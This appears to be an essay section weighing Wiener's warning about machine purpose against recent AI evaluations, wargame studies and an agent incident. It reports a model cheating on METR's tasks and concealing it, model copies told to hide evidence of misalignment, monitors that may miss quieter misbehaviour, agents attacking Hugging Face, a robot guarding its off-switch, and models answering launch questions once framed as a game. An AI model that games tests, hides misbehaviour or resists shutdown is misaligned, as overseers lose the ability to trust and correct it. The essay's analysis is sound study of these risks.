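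Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that language models have goals of their own. A living thing must keep rebuilding itself or die, so natural selection has given it drives to survive and to compete for resources. A language model has no such need. Its goal comes from the user's request, and its output is for somebody else. If Heylighen is right, Wiener's phrase fits a chatbot better than it fitted Samuel's program, because each user puts in a new purpose with each request.

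The CoinRun agent had no need to survive either, and it still learned a goal nobody intended. Heylighen's argument therefore counts against an inborn will to live more than against inner misalignment. He also responds to the idea that a machine might protect itself only as a means to another end, as Russell's coffee robot does. He argues that so many variables interact in the real world that no possible computer could evaluate all the outcomes, so no machine can pursue one goal perfectly. That seems correct, but the coffee robot can find a reason to protect its switch without evaluating all the outcomes.

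Some engineers deliberately leave a machine's purpose open. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) describes robots whose only assigned task is to learn as much as possible. Signals for novelty, surprise or improving skill lead such a robot to set goals that its designers did not choose. Van Lier and colleagues concede that this is remote from most practical robotics, where people build a machine for a particular job. But the same techniques can help a robot whose instructions are vague or whose surroundings change, and its designers then cannot fully anticipate what it will learn.

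### Machines that understand the request

By the 1960s Wiener expected even learning machines to be literal-minded. Chatbots give some reason to doubt this. If the father in *The Monkey's Paw* asked one how to raise £200, it would probably suggest selling something or working extra hours, even if he didn't say that he wanted his son to live.

In discussing the King Midas problem, Heylighen agrees with Russell that nobody can write human values down as a complete formula. A shopper who compares products on, say, 24 criteria would have to score each product on each one and decide how much each counts. If the criteria in each pair can also affect each other, there are 24 × 23 ÷ 2 = 276 further relationships to specify. People manage without doing this because most of their values are implicit. Heylighen explains that a language model can absorb these values without a list because it learns from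 text in which people have already applied them.

Heylighen therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis for language models. The thesis holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. The usual illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined superintelligence, which is told to make as many paperclips as possible and converts the universe, people included, into paperclips. Heylighen's objection resembles Pinker's, that a machine intelligent enough to do this would understand that nobody meant it to, but Heylighen adds an account of where that understanding comes from.

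But tests of current models suggest that a model can infer people's intentions without acting on them, just as a swindler can understand what his victim wants and still cheat him.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. This is METR's usual measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. METR counts it as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model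 it had tested using the same software.

The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

One set of results can give such different answers because the success rate depends on how the testers count cheating. If the model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three, its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the testers leave those tasks out (three out of six), and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length would then be too hard for the model, exactly at its limit, or comfortably within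 its reach. METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement.

A model that uses a forbidden strategy is pursuing a high score instead of following its instructions, so this is not quite literal-mindedness. METR also reports that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, which would be odd if it had merely misunderstood the task. A likely explanation is that training rewards models for passing tests, although METR did not establish the cause.

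Critics of the Midas argument therefore seem right about requests, since a language model often infers what a user has left unsaid. But the argument still applies to the reward that developers use in training. Gabriel gives an older example of that kind of failure, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled collecting points and never finished the race. That agent learned only from a score, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had also learned from human writing what people mean by a rule and still broke some rules.

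Heylighen accepts that this problem, which researchers call reward hacking, is real, and he compares it to teachers who drill pupils for an exam instead of educating them. For him the remaining task is to make models apply the values they have learned. METR's caveat also helps the critics, because it believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Some of the cases may reflect unclear instructions, which developers can improve. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

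### Which purpose, and whose

Even a machine that reliably served people's wishes would have to serve some wishes over others. Gabriel distinguishes six things that people might want an AI system to follow. The middle column below applies them to an invented version of Wiener's bottle factory, whose owner has told the machine to make as many bottles as it can.

| What the machine follows | What it does | Gabriel's objection |
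|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Runs the line at full speed | People cannot state everything they care about |
| Expressed intentions | Makes as many bottles as he can sell | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | Keeps producing at a loss, because he has always done so to outdo a rival | People make choices that harm themselves or others |
| Informed preferences | Cuts production, because he would want that if he knew sales were about to fall | A rational, well-informed person can still have harmful aims |
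| Interests | Steers him towards a safer business and shorter hours | What is good for one person may wrong another |
| Values | Also considers his workers and the river behind the plant | People disagree about the values and about who should choose them |

Wiener's "really desire" is closest to informed preferences, since the owner would not want a warehouse full of unsold bottles if he knew about it. But a fully informed owner might also want to ruin his rival, and a machine that helped him do so would satisfy Wiener's sentence.

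Gabriel adds that the user of a very fast system may not have formed any intention about the situation the system faces. The system then needs some other basis for its decisions.

Gabriel thinks the best target is a set of moral principles, which can let people direct a machine within limits that protect others. People will not agree on the true moral theory, so he looks for a fair way to choose principles they can all accept. Whoever chooses them must decide, for example, whether future generations and animals count.

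Letting the machine learn values from human behaviour doesn't avoid the choice. As Gabriel points out, somebody has to select the behaviour, and what people do is not a reliable guide to what they ought to do. This is also a problem for Heylighen's optimism. Human writing contains cruelty and propaganda as well as common sense, so a model that absorbs its values from text absorbs some that nobody would want it to apply.

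van Lier and colleagues draw a more drastic conclusion. Whoever selects the values may not represent everyone, the values may conflict, they will change over time, and engineers may fail to convey them fully to a machine. They infer that complete alignment is impossible, so designers should make sure that the failures that remain are acceptable. Their model is a playground. Nobody can stop children falling, but a builder can keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft. The remaining risk should be limited and justified, and people should be able to revise their assessment of it.

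If they are right, nobody can meet Wiener's demand to be "quite sure" of the purpose. Their alternative suits a household robot that might put the plates in the wrong cupboard, but it does not make a nuclear launching machine acceptable, because no builder can limit the harm from that machine's mistakes. For such a machine, their argument supports the strict reading of Wiener's sentence, which is that people should not start it.

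A defender of Wiener could reply that people often agree on what they do not want even when they cannot agree on an ideal. Nobody in the bottle factory wants bankruptcy, and few people in any country want a nuclear war. In such cases, a minimal purpose that nearly everyone shares is enough for Wiener's sentence to apply. Gabriel acknowledges this minimal kind of alignment, but thinks people may eventually want more than avoiding disaster.

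### Finding out too late

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

The connection with Wiener is inferred from these dates, but they closely fit his account of intervention. OpenAI could act against its agents once it knew what they had done, but until then it was like Wiener's patient with ataxia, who has working muscles but lacks sensation. The attack lasted long enough that an engineer who knew about it on the first day could have interrupted it, so, like the bottle factory, it illustrates Wiener's point about missing data better than his point about speed.

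One can object that most uses of AI don't meet the condition in Wiener's sentence, that we cannot efficiently interfere. A person who asks a chatbot for advice reads the answer before acting on it and can ignore a bad one. In June METR also judged that current models' limited capability, more than their alignment, kept down the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. It was somewhat reassured by OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use of models, which had revealed misbehaviour.

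METR reasoned that if monitors catch open misbehaviour, they would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too. That reassurance could disappear if later models misbehaved less visibly. If monitors find 20 incidents one year and two the next, the model may be misbehaving a tenth as often, or it may be misbehaving just as often while the monitors catch a tenth as much of it. METR thinks the second explanation is plausible, partly because OpenAI told it about incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

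Wiener thought people would lack data because machines act quickly. He did not consider that a machine's own output might make the data less reliable. As a partial safeguard against this, OpenAI avoids penalising a model for what it writes while working through a problem, so that training is less likely to teach the model to hide its intentions there.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Wiener's worst case was a machine that decides when to launch nuclear missiles. No government has publicly adopted one. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models may still shape the advice those people receive, and researchers have begun to study what the models recommend.

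Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of themselves, which made 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, a model:

1. assessed the situation, its opponent and itself;
2. predicted the opponent's next action;
3. announced what it intended to do;
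4. privately chose what it would actually do, from 30 options between complete surrender and an all-out nuclear attack.

Both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that made them more severe than the model had chosen.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. All-out attack occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that an accident escalated. No model selected any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

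The rules of the game closely resemble the ones Wiener feared. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity. Payne's ladder assigns 80 to a full conventional assault and 450 to a limited nuclear strike, so a state that answered the assault with the strike would gain territory based on a difference of 370. A large enough lead in territory won the game outright. The rules also reduced each side's military forces but, as Payne describes them, did not count dead civilians. He writes that he assumed each state's goal was its own security, and that the code did not make this explicit.

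A player that pursued territory under these rules had a reason to use nuclear weapons, as the players did under the RAND mathematicians' table of losses in the 1950s. Some of Payne's scenarios also encouraged nuclear use. In one, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Another mentioned the taboo against nuclear weapons, then added that "all options must be considered". The high rate of nuclear use may therefore be due to the game at least as much as to the models.

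The 95 per cent figure may include games in which a side threatened cities without firing anything. Payne measured use by the height of an action on the ladder, and two kinds of threat are higher on it than a limited strike. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding.

One result is harder to explain by the rules alone. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and rarely went beyond nuclear signalling. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in all of them. Payne suggests that RLHF taught it to avoid escalation for its own sake, and that the prospect of certain defeat could override this. That goal would have come from training rather than from the game's designer. But Payne admits that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this, and his deadlines came with different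 scenarios, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

An earlier wargame with five older models slightly supports the suggestion. According to Stanford HAI's summary, the most escalatory model was the only one without RLHF. But that model could differ from the other four in many other ways.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating such games as evidence about nuclear war. Wargames are useful because they reveal how people think under pressure, and a game between models reveals only how models behave. Panda and Reddie also suggest why the models escalated. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Models learn from those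 public statements but not from the private discussions in which officials express more doubt.

The first objection matters less for Wiener's argument than for military planning, since he was asking about machines. The second adds to his argument. He feared that people with an interest in war would distort the assumptions of a war game. Panda and Reddie think it plausible, but not certain, that statements governments wrote to frighten their enemies influenced the advice a machine would give.

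Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models many variations of 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, though the models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. When asked whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, the models nearly always answered no.

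The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Payne counted whole games. These averaged about 16 turns with two players, or some 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent. The rest of the difference could come from Payne's rules, his scenarios or the way players react to each other.

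Neither study included people who faced the same choices, so neither can show whether the models are more or less warlike than human leaders. The studies also don't reproduce Wiener's machine, which would have learned its policy by playing the war game over and over. The models they tested had no training in the game. The studies therefore offer evidence about the advice an official might get from a general-purpose model, but only weak evidence about a machine built to win.

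Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often contradicted themselves. When they repeated a question with the options in a different order, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

The wording of the question matters too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave nine models the same history of a crisis, varying only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer a direct question about launching, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

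Wiener asked people to be sure which purpose they had put into a machine. A model that recommends a nuclear threat on one attempt and not on the next may have no settled purpose, and an official who asks it only once would not find that out.
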